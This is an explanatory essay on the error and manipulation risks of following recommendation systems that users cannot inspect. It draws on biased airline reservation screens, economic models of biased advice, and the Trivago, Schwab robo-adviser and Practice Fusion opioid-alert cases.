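# Manipulation and error risks when people act on recommendations they cannot inspect

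## What it means to act on a recommendation that cannot be inspected

A recommendation system is software that selects, orders or describes options for a person. Examples include the software that ranks hotels on a booking site and a chatbot that advises on which laptop to buy. The operator is the company that runs the system and decides what it should achieve. People use these systems to choose hotels, investments, driving routes, medical treatments and everyday purchases, and they mostly cannot check how the system arrived at its answer.

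Take a traveller who needs a room in Lisbon for two nights. The traveller types in the dates, a booking site returns a list, and the traveller books the hotel at the top. Nothing about this is foolish. Comparing four hundred hotels by hand would take days, and the top one is probably decent. But the traveller cannot see:

- which hotels the site left out, and whether it did so because they were full, because they had no contract with the site, or by mistake;
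- what counted toward the ranking, and how heavily;
- whether the top hotel pays the site more than the hotels below it (a question that reached an Australian court in the case of the price-comparison site Trivago);
- whether someone else searching for the same dates would get a different order;
- whether the facts behind the ranking, such as the distance to the station, are right.

Inspecting a recommendation means seeing which options the system considered, how it scored them and who paid for placement, in enough detail to judge the result. A traveller who can't inspect a hotel recommendation can still read reviews or look at a map. These help in judging the hotel but are little help in judging the ranking, because a pleasant hotel can top a list that omits a better, cheaper one.

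### From candidates to a choice

A typical recommendation system works in four stages. It first gathers candidates. A hotel booking site, for example, selects from its database the hotels in Lisbon with a free room on the right nights. It then scores each candidate by reducing many facts about the hotel, such as its price, reviews, location, and how often similar customers booked it, to a single number. Next, it puts the candidates in order, usually by score, though the operator may reserve certain places for options whose sellers pay for promotion. Finally, it determines how the results are presented, including how many hotels fit on the first page, which get a large photograph, and which carry a badge such as "great value".

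The operator can influence the outcome at any of these stages, and a small change in scoring is enough. Suppose the site scores each hotel by adding two numbers. The first is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the hotel suits the traveller. The second is the hotel's commission payment, the money a seller pays the operator for a sale or a click, as a share of the room price. Hotel A scores 0.80 for suitability and pays 10 percent, for a total of 0.90. Hotel B scores 0.76 and pays 18 percent, for a total of 0.94, so it ranks first. If the site had given the payment less than half that weight, Hotel A would have ranked first. The list would look equally natural to the traveller either way. (The figures are invented, and real formulas have far more terms.)

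A chatbot combines the last three stages. When a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, it may find candidates through a web search or draw on its training data. It then writes a paragraph that names two or three hotels and gives reasons for them. There may be no table of scores and no second page of results for the user to check. The choice of hotels, their order and the warmth of the description all emerge as the chatbot writes. The operator can also shape the paragraph through the system prompt, a set of instructions to the chatbot that the user normally does not see.

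### Three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people cannot inspect systems that classify and rank, such as search engines, spam filters and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or a state keeps the workings to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code and would learn nothing from it if it were published. The third comes from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they run. A ranking model trained on millions of past bookings may combine thousands of signals, with weights that no person chose. Its engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why the model ranked Hotel B above Hotel A.

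Releasing operators' source code, as people often propose, would cure only secrecy among Burrell's three kinds of opacity, and probably not all of that. The code of a learned ranking system describes how the model learns and how the site applies it, but much of the system's behaviour depends on the learned weights and the data behind them. Payment terms are usually in contracts and databases. Lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a journalist, a rival or a regulator can read the code on the traveller's behalf. Complexity is the hardest to address, because it prevents even experts from understanding the system, and publishing more does not remove it.

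### Tilted or simply wrong

Suppose the Lisbon hotel turns out to be a bad choice. The site may have ranked it first because the operator earned more from it. Or the site may have had the wrong coordinates and listed the hotel as five minutes from the station when it is a forty-minute walk away. The traveller is stuck with the room either way, but the operator profits from the biased ranking and gains nothing from the wrong coordinates, which it would presumably correct if somebody reported them. A "sponsored" label might address the first problem and a better map the second, but neither would help with the other. The two cases can overlap, since a mistake that happens to bring in money may go unexamined for longer than one that costs money.

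Steering is any influence, fair or unfair, that the operator has on which option a person picks. For example, a site steers fairly when it lists quiet hotels first for someone who asked for quiet. Manipulation is steering that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, though the exact test is disputed. A nudge is a change in how options appear that shifts people's choices while leaving every option open and every price unchanged. A dark pattern is an interface design that benefits the operator by pushing people into choices they would not otherwise make.

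The main term for the error risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Automation bias can lead a traveller to follow the wrong coordinates without checking a map that is one tap away.

### The airline reservation screens

Airline reservation systems are a well-documented early case of tilted recommendations. From the mid-1970s, several large US airlines placed computer terminals in travel agents' offices. An agent typed in a route and a time, and the terminal listed flights by the airline that owned the system and by its rivals. By 1983 travel agents booked about 60 percent of airline flights, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. Nearly 90 percent of the revenue that agencies booked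 came from agencies with such systems. American Airlines owned the largest system, Sabre, and United Airlines owned the next largest, Apollo. Few agents had more than one system.

Staff at American Airlines learned that travel agents tended to choose the first flight listed, even when it was not the best match for the request. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the airline used this tendency in a practice its employees called "screen science". Agents and competitors began to notice that the first flight was often one of American's, and much longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

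*United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, gives an example of how an airline's reservation system can favor its own flights in the list a travel agent sees. United has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at 12:25, and its rival Frontier has an identical one at noon. When a customer asks for a flight at around noon, United's system adds a hidden 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, which ranks it as a 12:30 departure and puts United's flight first. The screen still showed the true departure times, and the court thought a moderately alert agent would see which flight was more convenient. The technique still worked because many customers did not much care about the exact time. A screen also had room for only eight flights, so a few such penalties could push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent might never call up.

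This was self-preferencing, meaning that an operator ranks its own products above comparable ones from rivals. Before regulation every airline-owned system did it, as the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) states. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny it. He told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for having created the system. (Sandvig and colleagues take the testimony from a 1996 account by Petzinger.)

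Display order clearly affected bookings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Agents were most likely to book the first flight listed, partly because it was often the best one. But the Department of Transportation found that a flight also gained bookings from its position alone, and that the airlines had long known this. A 1983 analysis for United estimated the gain from equipping an agent with Apollo, instead of another airline's system, at 13 percent of revenue. United later argued that only about half of this was added sales, and that the rest was business it would have lost if a rival's system had gone into the same office. The GAO considered the evidence insufficient to settle the amount.

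Two years later a GAO official, Rezendes (1988), told Congress in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry* that, according to the owners' analyses, having a system had raised an airline's revenue by 9 to 24 percent before the government banned biased displays and by 9 to 15 percent afterwards. Most of the gain should have disappeared if it had come entirely from screen order. The Department of Transportation attributed what remained to a "halo effect", the goodwill between an airline and the agents who used its terminals, though some of it may also have come from new forms of bias. These percentages are therefore a better measure of the value of owning the system than of the effect of being listed first.

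The ban came from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines. At the request of Congress, the Board began investigating alongside the Justice Department in 1982. It issued its rule in July 1984 and put it into effect that November. The rule prohibited systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. The Board had concluded that agents and their customers could not prevent or offset biased displays. A later printing of the rule, the Department of Transportation's *Display of information* (2012), also requires each system to give anyone who asks its ranking criteria, the weight of each one, and the specifications its programmers used. Sandvig and colleagues trace that duty to 1984. This disclosure is close to the source-code release that people now propose for other systems. It suited the technology of the time, when programmers wrote the ranking rules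 by hand and another programmer could follow them.

United challenged the rules in court and lost. Several of the owners then looked for ways around them. The ban covered only a system's main display, so some systems added biased secondary displays until regulators closed that gap in 1992. Others could pick criteria that mentioned no airline but happened to fit the owner's flights. The Department of Transportation described how Apollo, by then jointly owned by United, US Airways and others, relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the customer's requested time. This seemingly helpful criterion favoured the connecting flights of Apollo's main US owners, which ran their networks through hubs, and pushed down more convenient one-stop flights on a single plane by airlines such as Alaska and Midwest Express. Detecting the bias required checking which flights ranked highest, because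 the criterion itself did not reveal it. The Department responded in 1997 by requiring every display either to give real weight to total travel time or to favour single-plane flights over connections. Agencies could also install outside software that rearranged the display, but relatively few seem to have done so, and most agents saw the system's own order.

The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended most of the rules that January and the ban on display bias in July. US airlines had by then sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the main reason for regulating them, though the Department still saw some risk that systems would sell favourable placement to airlines. The present US rule, the Department's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), covers internet flight search tools as well as travel agents' terminals. It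 requires a system to display the flights that best match the user's search criteria at least as prominently as any others. Beyond that, a system may favour particular airlines if it states at the top of each page of results that the order is not neutral and that certain airlines get preferential treatment. The notice does not have to name those airlines or say how strongly the system favours them.

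## Why good and bad recommendations look alike to the person who follows them

Travel agents, who booked flights all day and could see rival departure times on the same screen, eventually noticed that American Airlines' flights kept appearing first. A traveller who books two hotels a year has much less evidence for spotting a bias like this. Even after the stay, the traveller knows only how one hotel out of hundreds turned out.

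### Credence goods

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can judge before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge only by consuming it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even afterwards. The usual examples are repairs and medical treatment, where the seller also diagnoses what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries about unnecessary work after the repair and the bill.

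The outcome of following a recommendation may not show whether the recommendation was good. Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the examples of a customer whose brakes work after a garage replaces shoes that were still good, and a patient who feels fine after losing a healthy appendix. A bad outcome is also inconclusive, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

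One night in a hotel room is enough to judge the noise and the mattress, so the room is an experience good. The recommendation of that room is a credence good, because the traveller never stays in the lower-ranked hotels and so cannot tell whether this one suited them better.

How much people can learn about the options they rejected depends on the kind of choice. A driver never learns how long the other road would have taken. An investor can look up what the rejected fund returned, but luck affects any one fund's result so much that the comparison is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

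Researchers with far more data than any one customer also have trouble telling good recommendations from bad ones. In *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) point out that purchase records alone make it hard to tell whether an item at the top of a page sells well because of its position or because people like it anyway. To find out, one has to compare what people chose with what they would have chosen under a different ordering. An operator can make that comparison by showing different lists to different customers, but each customer sees only one list.

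### What a wary follower can learn from a biased adviser

Someone who cannot check advice can still reason about the adviser. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a follower can learn from a better-informed adviser with somewhat different aims. In the simplest version of their model, only the adviser knows a number x between 0 and 1. Suppose x is how much the traveller should spend on a room, where 0 is the cheapest on offer and 1 the most expensive. The traveller considers every value of x equally likely, hears a message from the adviser, and spends y.

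- The follower's loss is (y − x)², so the follower wants to spend exactly x.
- The adviser's loss is (y − x − b)², so the adviser wants the follower to spend b too much.

The number b is the adviser's bias. Messages cost nothing and nobody can verify them. The follower knows b.

Precise advice is not credible under these conditions. If the follower took the message "0.50" at face value, the adviser would send it when the truth was 0.50 − b. A follower who expected this would adjust the figure down, and the adviser would inflate it further. Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague advice can be credible, with the adviser in effect revealing only which of a few intervals contains x.

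Suppose there are two messages, "a cheap room will do" and "spend more", with a cutoff at t. A follower who hears "cheap" spends the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and one who hears "spend more" spends (1 + t)/2. The cutoff is stable only if an adviser who knows that x is exactly t has no preference between the messages, so the adviser's ideal spending, t + b, must lie halfway between those two amounts. Solving for t gives 1/2 − 2b, which is above zero only if b is below 1/4. With a larger bias, no message carries any information, and the follower does best to ignore the adviser. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, gives the rule for any number of messages: each cutoff is twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it.

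With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The follower spends 0.15 after hearing "cheap" and 0.65 after hearing "spend more". An adviser who knows that x is 0.3 would like the follower to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A third message would work only if b were below 1/12, so the adviser can use at most two. The advice is crude but useful, because it cuts the follower's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031.

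The follower spends the right amount on average (0.5, the average of x), so a known bias makes advice less precise but does not make people overspend. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, who would be better off with a smaller bias that followers could see. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a later survey, states the general lesson that more communication is possible when interests are closer, though an equilibrium in which nobody listens always exists.

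All of this depends on the follower knowing b, the adviser's bias. Users of a booking site don't know whether the operator's bias is 0.02 or 0.3, or whether it changed recently. The theory still mostly holds under some uncertainty. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the adviser may or may not be biased. Low reports remain believable in that model, because an adviser who wants people to spend more has no reason to send them, and the follower is still right on average. But that follower knows the odds of facing a biased adviser and makes full use of them, which is a lot to expect of someone booking a room.

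### Followers who take advice at face value

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, added naive followers, who believe what they hear. On a scale with no upper limit, the adviser now reports x + b/α, where α is the share of naive followers. With b = 0.1 and half the followers naive, the exaggeration is 0.2. Wary followers subtract 0.2 and spend the right amount. Naive followers overspend by 0.2, twice the 0.1 the adviser wants. The average follower therefore overspends by 0.1, so the adviser gets the overall result it wanted even though half the followers corrected for the exaggeration.

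If only one follower in ten is naive, the exaggeration grows to 1.0, and each naive follower is worse off than when more followers are naive.

Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for regulation that the original model does not provide. An investment firm whose clients are all wary would want to separate its research from its deal-making voluntarily, because its bias only makes its advice less useful. But a firm with some naive clients profits from the bias and may keep it. Forcing the separation would protect the naive clients and leave the wary ones, who already adjust for the bias, no worse off.

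Educating people is a less certain remedy than reducing the adviser's bias. Ottaviani and Squintani put an upper limit on the scale and found that the adviser reveals x, the value the adviser knows, exactly when it is low but only roughly when it is high. Reducing the adviser's bias widens the range of values revealed exactly. That range shrinks as the share of naive followers falls, so teaching some people to be suspicious can leave everyone with less information.

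Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, reach a different view of warnings in a model of brokers who advise on financial products. When customers do not realise that a broker has a conflict of interest, the companies behind the products charge nothing for the advice and raise both product prices and the broker's commissions. According to Inderst's slides from a talk on this work, a general warning could make customers aware of the conflict and leave them better off, but it would not be in the firms' interest. The two models seem to disagree because naivety has a different effect in each. In Ottaviani and Squintani's model, naive followers limit exaggeration, because an adviser who exaggerates too much leads them to go further than the adviser wants, whereas in Inderst and Ottaviani's model naivety mostly keeps prices high. A hotel site that is free to use and earns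 its money from hotels looks more like the brokers.

Commissions bias a broker's recommendation, but they can also give the broker a reason to find out which product suits the customer.

### Bad recommendations that wary buyers still follow

*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that customers don't have to be gullible to follow bad recommendations. The buyers in its model know exactly how often the seller recommends a product to people it does not suit, and they follow the recommendation anyway.

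The model has one seller and two groups of buyers. Picky buyers value the product highly if it suits them and very little if it doesn't, but they can't tell beforehand whether it will. Flexible buyers value it moderately either way. The seller knows which group each buyer belongs to and whom the product suits, but must charge every buyer on its site the same price. Serving a badly matched buyer costs more than the product is worth to that buyer.

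In an example with invented figures and Peitz and Sobolev's formulas, a running shoe costs $75 to supply and has 150 possible buyers. Sixty are picky, and the shoe is worth $110 to the 30 it fits and $30 to the 30 it doesn't. The other 90 are flexible and would pay $90. If the site charges $90 and, among picky buyers, recommends the shoe only to those it fits, it sells 120 pairs and earns $1,800. Each of those 30 picky buyers gets a shoe worth $20 more to them than they paid.

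The seller can use up that $20 by also recommending the shoe to ten of the thirty people it does not fit. A picky buyer who sees the recommendation now has a three-in-four chance of a good fit, so the shoe is worth 0.75 × $110 + 0.25 × $30 = $90 on average. That equals the price, so following the recommendation is still barely reasonable. The site sells ten more pairs and earns $1,950.

| Buyers at $90 | Pairs | Worth to each buyer | Each buyer's gain | Seller's gain per pair |
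|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picky, shoe fits | 30 | $110 | +$20 | $15 |
| Picky, shoe does not fit | 10 | $30 | −$60 | $15 |
| Flexible | 90 | $90 | $0 | $15 |

The thirty lucky buyers gain $600 in total, which offsets the $600 lost by the ten unlucky ones. Society loses $45 on each of the ten bad sales, or $450 in total. All forty picky buyers saw the same recommendation. The ten unlucky buyers soon learn that the shoe hurts, but they don't learn whether the seller knew it would.

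Inflating recommendations is profitable only when buyers differ. If everyone were picky, each bad recommendation would reduce the price the seller could charge, and the seller would lose more from that than it gained from the extra sale. Recommendations would change nothing if everyone were flexible. When picky buyers are common enough, the seller prefers to recommend honestly, charge picky buyers $110, and leave flexible buyers to a less convenient outlet that gives no recommendations. If a buyer would pay $10 to avoid the inconvenience, the seller switches to honest recommendations when about 57 percent of buyers are picky.

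Banning inflated recommendations does not always help. Peitz and Sobolev consider a site that recommends products while a separate seller sets the prices. If few buyers are picky, the ban removes the waste. If somewhat more are, the site earns more by focusing on picky buyers and taking nearly all the profit from sales to them, while the seller serves flexible buyers through its own less convenient outlet. In the running-shoe case, with 40 percent picky buyers, the ban would reduce the total gain to everyone from $1,950 to $1,500. Buyers as a group never lose from the ban, so how bad this looks depends on how much one values the profits of sellers and sites.

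Even a truthful and useful recommendation can leave buyers worse off. *The paradox of platform recommendations* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) models a platform that shows people a second seller's version of the product they are looking at. The recommendation pushes the price down by making the sellers compete, but it also pushes the price up because people will pay more when they are surer of what they are buying. In niche markets the second effect can be larger, so that buyers lose overall, and those tend to be the markets where the platform gains from making the recommendation. No buyer could detect this from a purchase, because each one did get helpful information.

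### Forty-two years of weekly choices

Perhaps people could tell honest advice from biased advice if they kept count of how each turned out. Suppose that honest advice satisfies a person 80 percent of the time and biased advice 75 percent. Suppose also, generously, that the person follows one recommendation a week, alternates between an honest source and a biased one, and always knows afterwards whether the choice was satisfying.

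After a year, the person has followed 26 honest recommendations and 26 tilted ones. On average, about 21 of the honest ones and between 19 and 20 of the tilted ones will have turned out well. Chance alone typically moves the gap between the two success rates by about 12 percentage points in either direction, more than twice the true difference of 5 points.

A conventional statistical test accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none and asks for an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. The number of choices it needs of each kind is roughly

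(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

That makes 2,200 choices in all, or about 42 years at one a week. Someone who already knew that honest advice satisfies people exactly 80 percent of the time would need to test only the tilted source, but that would still take about ten years. Larger tilts are easier to catch, but even if tilted advice satisfied people only 60 percent of the time, comparing the two sources would take a little over three years.

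An outside auditor who pooled the weekly choices of a thousand such people would have 2,200 choices in just over two weeks. An operator with a million weekly users could measure the difference in an afternoon. A tilt of this size would disappoint an additional 50,000 of the operator's customers each week, but each customer would have only two or three additional disappointments a year and could not tell them from bad luck.

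The illustration makes the follower's position look better than it is because it uses satisfaction to measure the quality of a recommendation. A traveller who is perfectly satisfied with a hotel may still have paid $40 more than an equally good one would have cost.

### Whether reputation and competition keep operators honest

The usual reply is that operators stay honest to protect their reputations, so no one has to inspect their recommendations. On this view, a site that sends people to bad hotels will lose them to a better site.

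There is decent evidence that something like this happens among human experts. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from the German Automobile Association, which regularly checks the reliability of garages across the country. Garages facing more competition had less incentive to overcharge, and garages with little concern for their reputation had more. Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, ran a field experiment on computer repairs and found that online ratings helped customers find sellers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews. (Customers who had looked up their problem and told the repairer what they had learned paid more on average, not less.)

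Both results depend on conditions that recommendation systems often fail to meet. The evidence on garages came from an association that tested them, not from motorists' impressions. Ratings of repairers describe the party a customer might want to avoid, whereas ratings on a hotel site describe the hotels and not the site recommending them. A bad review punishes the hotel, but the site that listed it first may lose nothing.

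Sobel's survey covers models in which a follower consults two advisers who both know the truth. Honest advice from both can be an equilibrium if their biases are small compared with the range of possible choices. In the mechanism described in Wolitzky's lecture, the follower responds to disagreement by doing something extreme that both advisers dislike, so neither wants to cause a disagreement by lying. A traveller can do a mild version of this by checking two sites and booking directly with a hotel if they conflict. This works poorly if both sites take payments from the same hotels, since they may then agree on the wrong one.

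Competition did little to correct the bias in airline reservation screens, even after travel agents and rival airlines noticed it. An agency that switched systems got one biased in favor of a different owner, and the passengers who took the longer flights had not chosen the system.

Reputation can discipline an operator only if users, or someone acting for them, can recognise bad advice. Users must also blame the operator rather than the seller or bad luck, and they must have a better alternative. Finally, the business the operator stands to lose must be worth more than what it earns from biased recommendations. A system that recommends restaurants to locals who eat out twice a week and talk to each other comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but one that recommends mortgages does not, because most people take out only a few in their lives.

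Peitz and Sobolev's result limits the argument further. They assume that buyers know the seller's policy, and justify this by imagining early customers who publicly report how the product turned out and whether the site had recommended it to them. A reputation system could hardly provide more information, yet in their model the seller still recommends the shoe to the ten people it does not fit.

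## How operators tilt a ranking toward what pays them

A booking site that counts commission payments in its scores can lift a less suitable hotel to the top, as in the Lisbon example. Price-comparison sites can do something similar with the prices they show. They sell no rooms themselves. They show what different booking sites charge for a room in the same hotel, and a booking site pays them each time a traveller clicks on its offer. Suppose a comparison site scores every offer as

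score = −price + w × payment per click

and gives the highest-scoring offer the most prominent place. Price enters with a minus sign, so cheaper offers score higher. The weight w sets how many pounds of extra room price the site will accept in exchange for one more pound of payment.

For the room in Lisbon, one booking site charges £100 and pays the comparison site £1 per click, while another charges £108 and pays £4. (The figures are invented, and the payments are unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic easy.) The scores are −100 + w and −108 + 4w, so the more expensive offer ranks first when w is above 8/3, or about 2.67. With w = 4, the scores are −96 and −92, and a traveller who takes the top offer pays £8 more while the comparison site collects £3 more.

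Payments from sellers tilt a ranking only when they differ between sellers and the score counts the difference. If both booking sites paid £2, both scores would rise by 2w and the cheaper room would rank first whatever the weight. Counting the difference also makes sellers compete on how much they pay the operator. At w = 4, the cheaper booking site can regain first place by cutting its price below £96 or by raising its payment above £2, but only the price cut helps the traveller.

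Outsiders rarely see w, or its equivalent in a real system. In the next three cases, investigators obtained enough of the operator's code, internal analyses or emails to see how money had shaped the recommendation.

### Trivago's green price

Trivago's Australian television advertisements promised to find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its site showed one offer in large green type, three more in smaller type, and the rest behind a button marked "More deals". A higher price appeared in red above the green one and was at times struck through. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, point out that people tend to treat a prominent option as a recommendation even if the operator never calls it one. Trivago's users did so, and 93 percent of their roughly 111 million clicks on offers between December 2016 and September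 2019 were on the green price.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, demanded information from Trivago and sued it in August 2018. Each side hired a computer scientist to study the algorithm. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia judge set out what the two experts agreed on. Booking sites bid an amount they would pay Trivago per click. Trivago hid any offer whose bid fell below a minimum, so a cheap offer could be missing. It then computed a composite score from the room price, the bid and several other inputs, and displayed the offer with the highest score in green type.

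In 66.8 percent of listings, the green offer was not the cheapest. In 95.9 percent of those listings, Trivago earned more per click from the green offer than from the cheapest one. But the green price was within 1 percent of the lowest in 63.1 percent of listings, and more than 10 percent above it in about 11 percent.

The experts worked from the same data, covering four cities on three dates, but disagreed about how much the payment mattered. The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, trained a model to predict which offers had won and measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. Trivago's expert, Parkes, varied the inputs to the actual algorithm and measured how the winners changed.

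| Input | Share of influence, predicting actual winners | Share of influence, varying the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Room price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Payment per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Trivago's adjustment to the payment | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose ten booking sites ask between £100 and £102 for a room and pay between £1 and £4 per click. With w = 4, price can separate their scores by at most 2 points and payment by up to 12, so payment will usually decide the winner. A site asking £130 could not win with any of those payments. Someone who looked only at the winners would conclude that price hardly counts, even though price had already ruled out the expensive sites. For this reason, Parkes called the payment a tiebreaker. The judge doubted that the word fitted listings where the green offer cost substantially more than the cheapest.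 The judge also saw no need to choose between the methods, because payment was a very significant factor under either one.

Trivago disclosed some information about payments, but in places few users would look. From October 2017, users who hovered over an information button could read that the leading price depended on several factors, including "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". In April 2019 the site added the words "How payments to us affect ranking" beside the button. The judge still found that Trivago had misled people throughout the period by implying that the green offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage. The red price was also misleading. It came from the most expensive booking site and was sometimes for a better category of room, so the apparent saving could be the difference in price between a luxury room and a standard one.

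The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) gives unusually good figures for how much the tilt was worth. Trivago earned about A$92 million from 53.9 million clicks on green offers that were not the cheapest, or about A$1.71 per click. If the same people had clicked on the cheapest offer, Trivago would have earned A$53 million to A$58 million less, leaving it with 63 to 72 cents per click.

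The two sides estimated that travellers paid A$37 million more for their rooms than they would have at the cheapest offers, or about A$30 million more after allowing for cancellations. On the booking sites that shared their data with Trivago, about 3 percent of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held elsewhere, travellers overpaid by around A$23 per booking before cancellations. The booking sites received the extra money, and Trivago gained from the higher fees they paid it per click.

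The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million. Trivago argued for no more than A$15 million because, at its profit margin of 3.25 percent, the extra A$53 million in revenue had yielded only about A$1.7 million in profit. The judge also gave weight to the revenue, because Trivago spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site. The judge set the penalty at A$44.7 million, less than the extra revenue, and saw no evidence that Trivago had compensated any travellers. Trivago had already lost its appeal on liability in November 2020, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

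Even this case did not fully open the ranking to inspection. The experts gave their evidence in closed court, and the judge left the confidential details out of the published reasons. The experts also could not examine how Trivago measured the quality of booking sites' pages, which strongly influenced the adjustment to the sites' bids. Parkes had relied on Trivago's own description of that measure, but the judge declined to accept that it worked as described because Trivago had called none of its staff to prove it.

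### Schwab's cash holdings

When a recommendation is a mix of options, the operator can also tilt the proportions. The robo-adviser Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which uses software to choose clients' investments, put part of each portfolio in cash.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held, and it advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company's own analyses had shown that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

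Suppose a client invests $50,000 and the software keeps 10 percent in cash. If the bank lends that $5,000 at 3 percent and pays the client 0.5 percent, it keeps $125 a year. This equals an advisory fee of 0.25 percent on the whole portfolio, but no bill for it ever arrives. The client also gives up whatever the $5,000 would have earned in other investments. (These figures are invented; the SEC's announcement gives no loss per client.)

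The conduct ran from March 2015 to November 2018. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, which included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount of cash was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The SEC's complaint was that Schwab had not told clients what its own analyses showed. A client who believes the service is free can't compare its cost with an ordinary fee. The Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022) quotes Schwab as saying it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* called cash a key part of any sound investment strategy. Both defenses are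 reasonable, since many people would choose to pay through their cash holdings and a cautious investor may want some cash anyway, but neither answers the complaint about disclosure.

### Practice Fusion's prescribing alerts

The stakes were much higher with Practice Fusion, which supplied doctors with software for keeping patients' records, generally for free. When a patient's record met certain conditions, the software showed the doctor an alert suggesting that they consider some information, run a test or assess a symptom. Drug companies paid Practice Fusion to create some of these alerts.

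One of them prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then listed possible treatments, including opioids, without discussing which were medically appropriate. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted that it had sought payment from an opioid maker to build this alert, and that the purpose was to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. These drugs carry greater risks of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. The maker's leading product was approved only for severe pain that needed daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment and for which the alternatives were inadequate.

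The statement refers to the drugmaker only as "Pharma Co. X". The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) reports that Reuters, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Purdue.

The companies had started talking in 2013. Early on, they considered an alert to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they did not pursue it. By March 2015 the drugmaker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion pitched an alert based on the "brand objectives" of the drugmaker's three extended-release products. The alert's targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous and earned the drugmaker less.

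Practice Fusion's staff forecast that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. The company understood that selling alerts based on such returns was illegal, and one employee told colleagues to keep the return figure out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. The aim, according to another email, was to "sell it as a study". The proposal included a study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

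The drugmaker's marketing department paid nearly $1 million and helped design the alert. In January 2016 its director of electronic marketing suggested adding a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid, expecting this to prompt them to reconsider the treatment at a follow-up. Practice Fusion had proposed "unbranded" messages, so doctors would have seen what looked like neutral clinical advice.

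An individual doctor had almost no chance of noticing the effect. According to the Los Angeles Times, the software reached roughly 30,000 practices, so the forecast amounts to fewer than one additional patient for every ten practices. This was a sales forecast, and the number of patients who actually received opioids because of the alert may have been quite different. The evidence of the scheme came from the company's internal emails and presentations. The department did not disclose in its announcement what first prompted the investigation.

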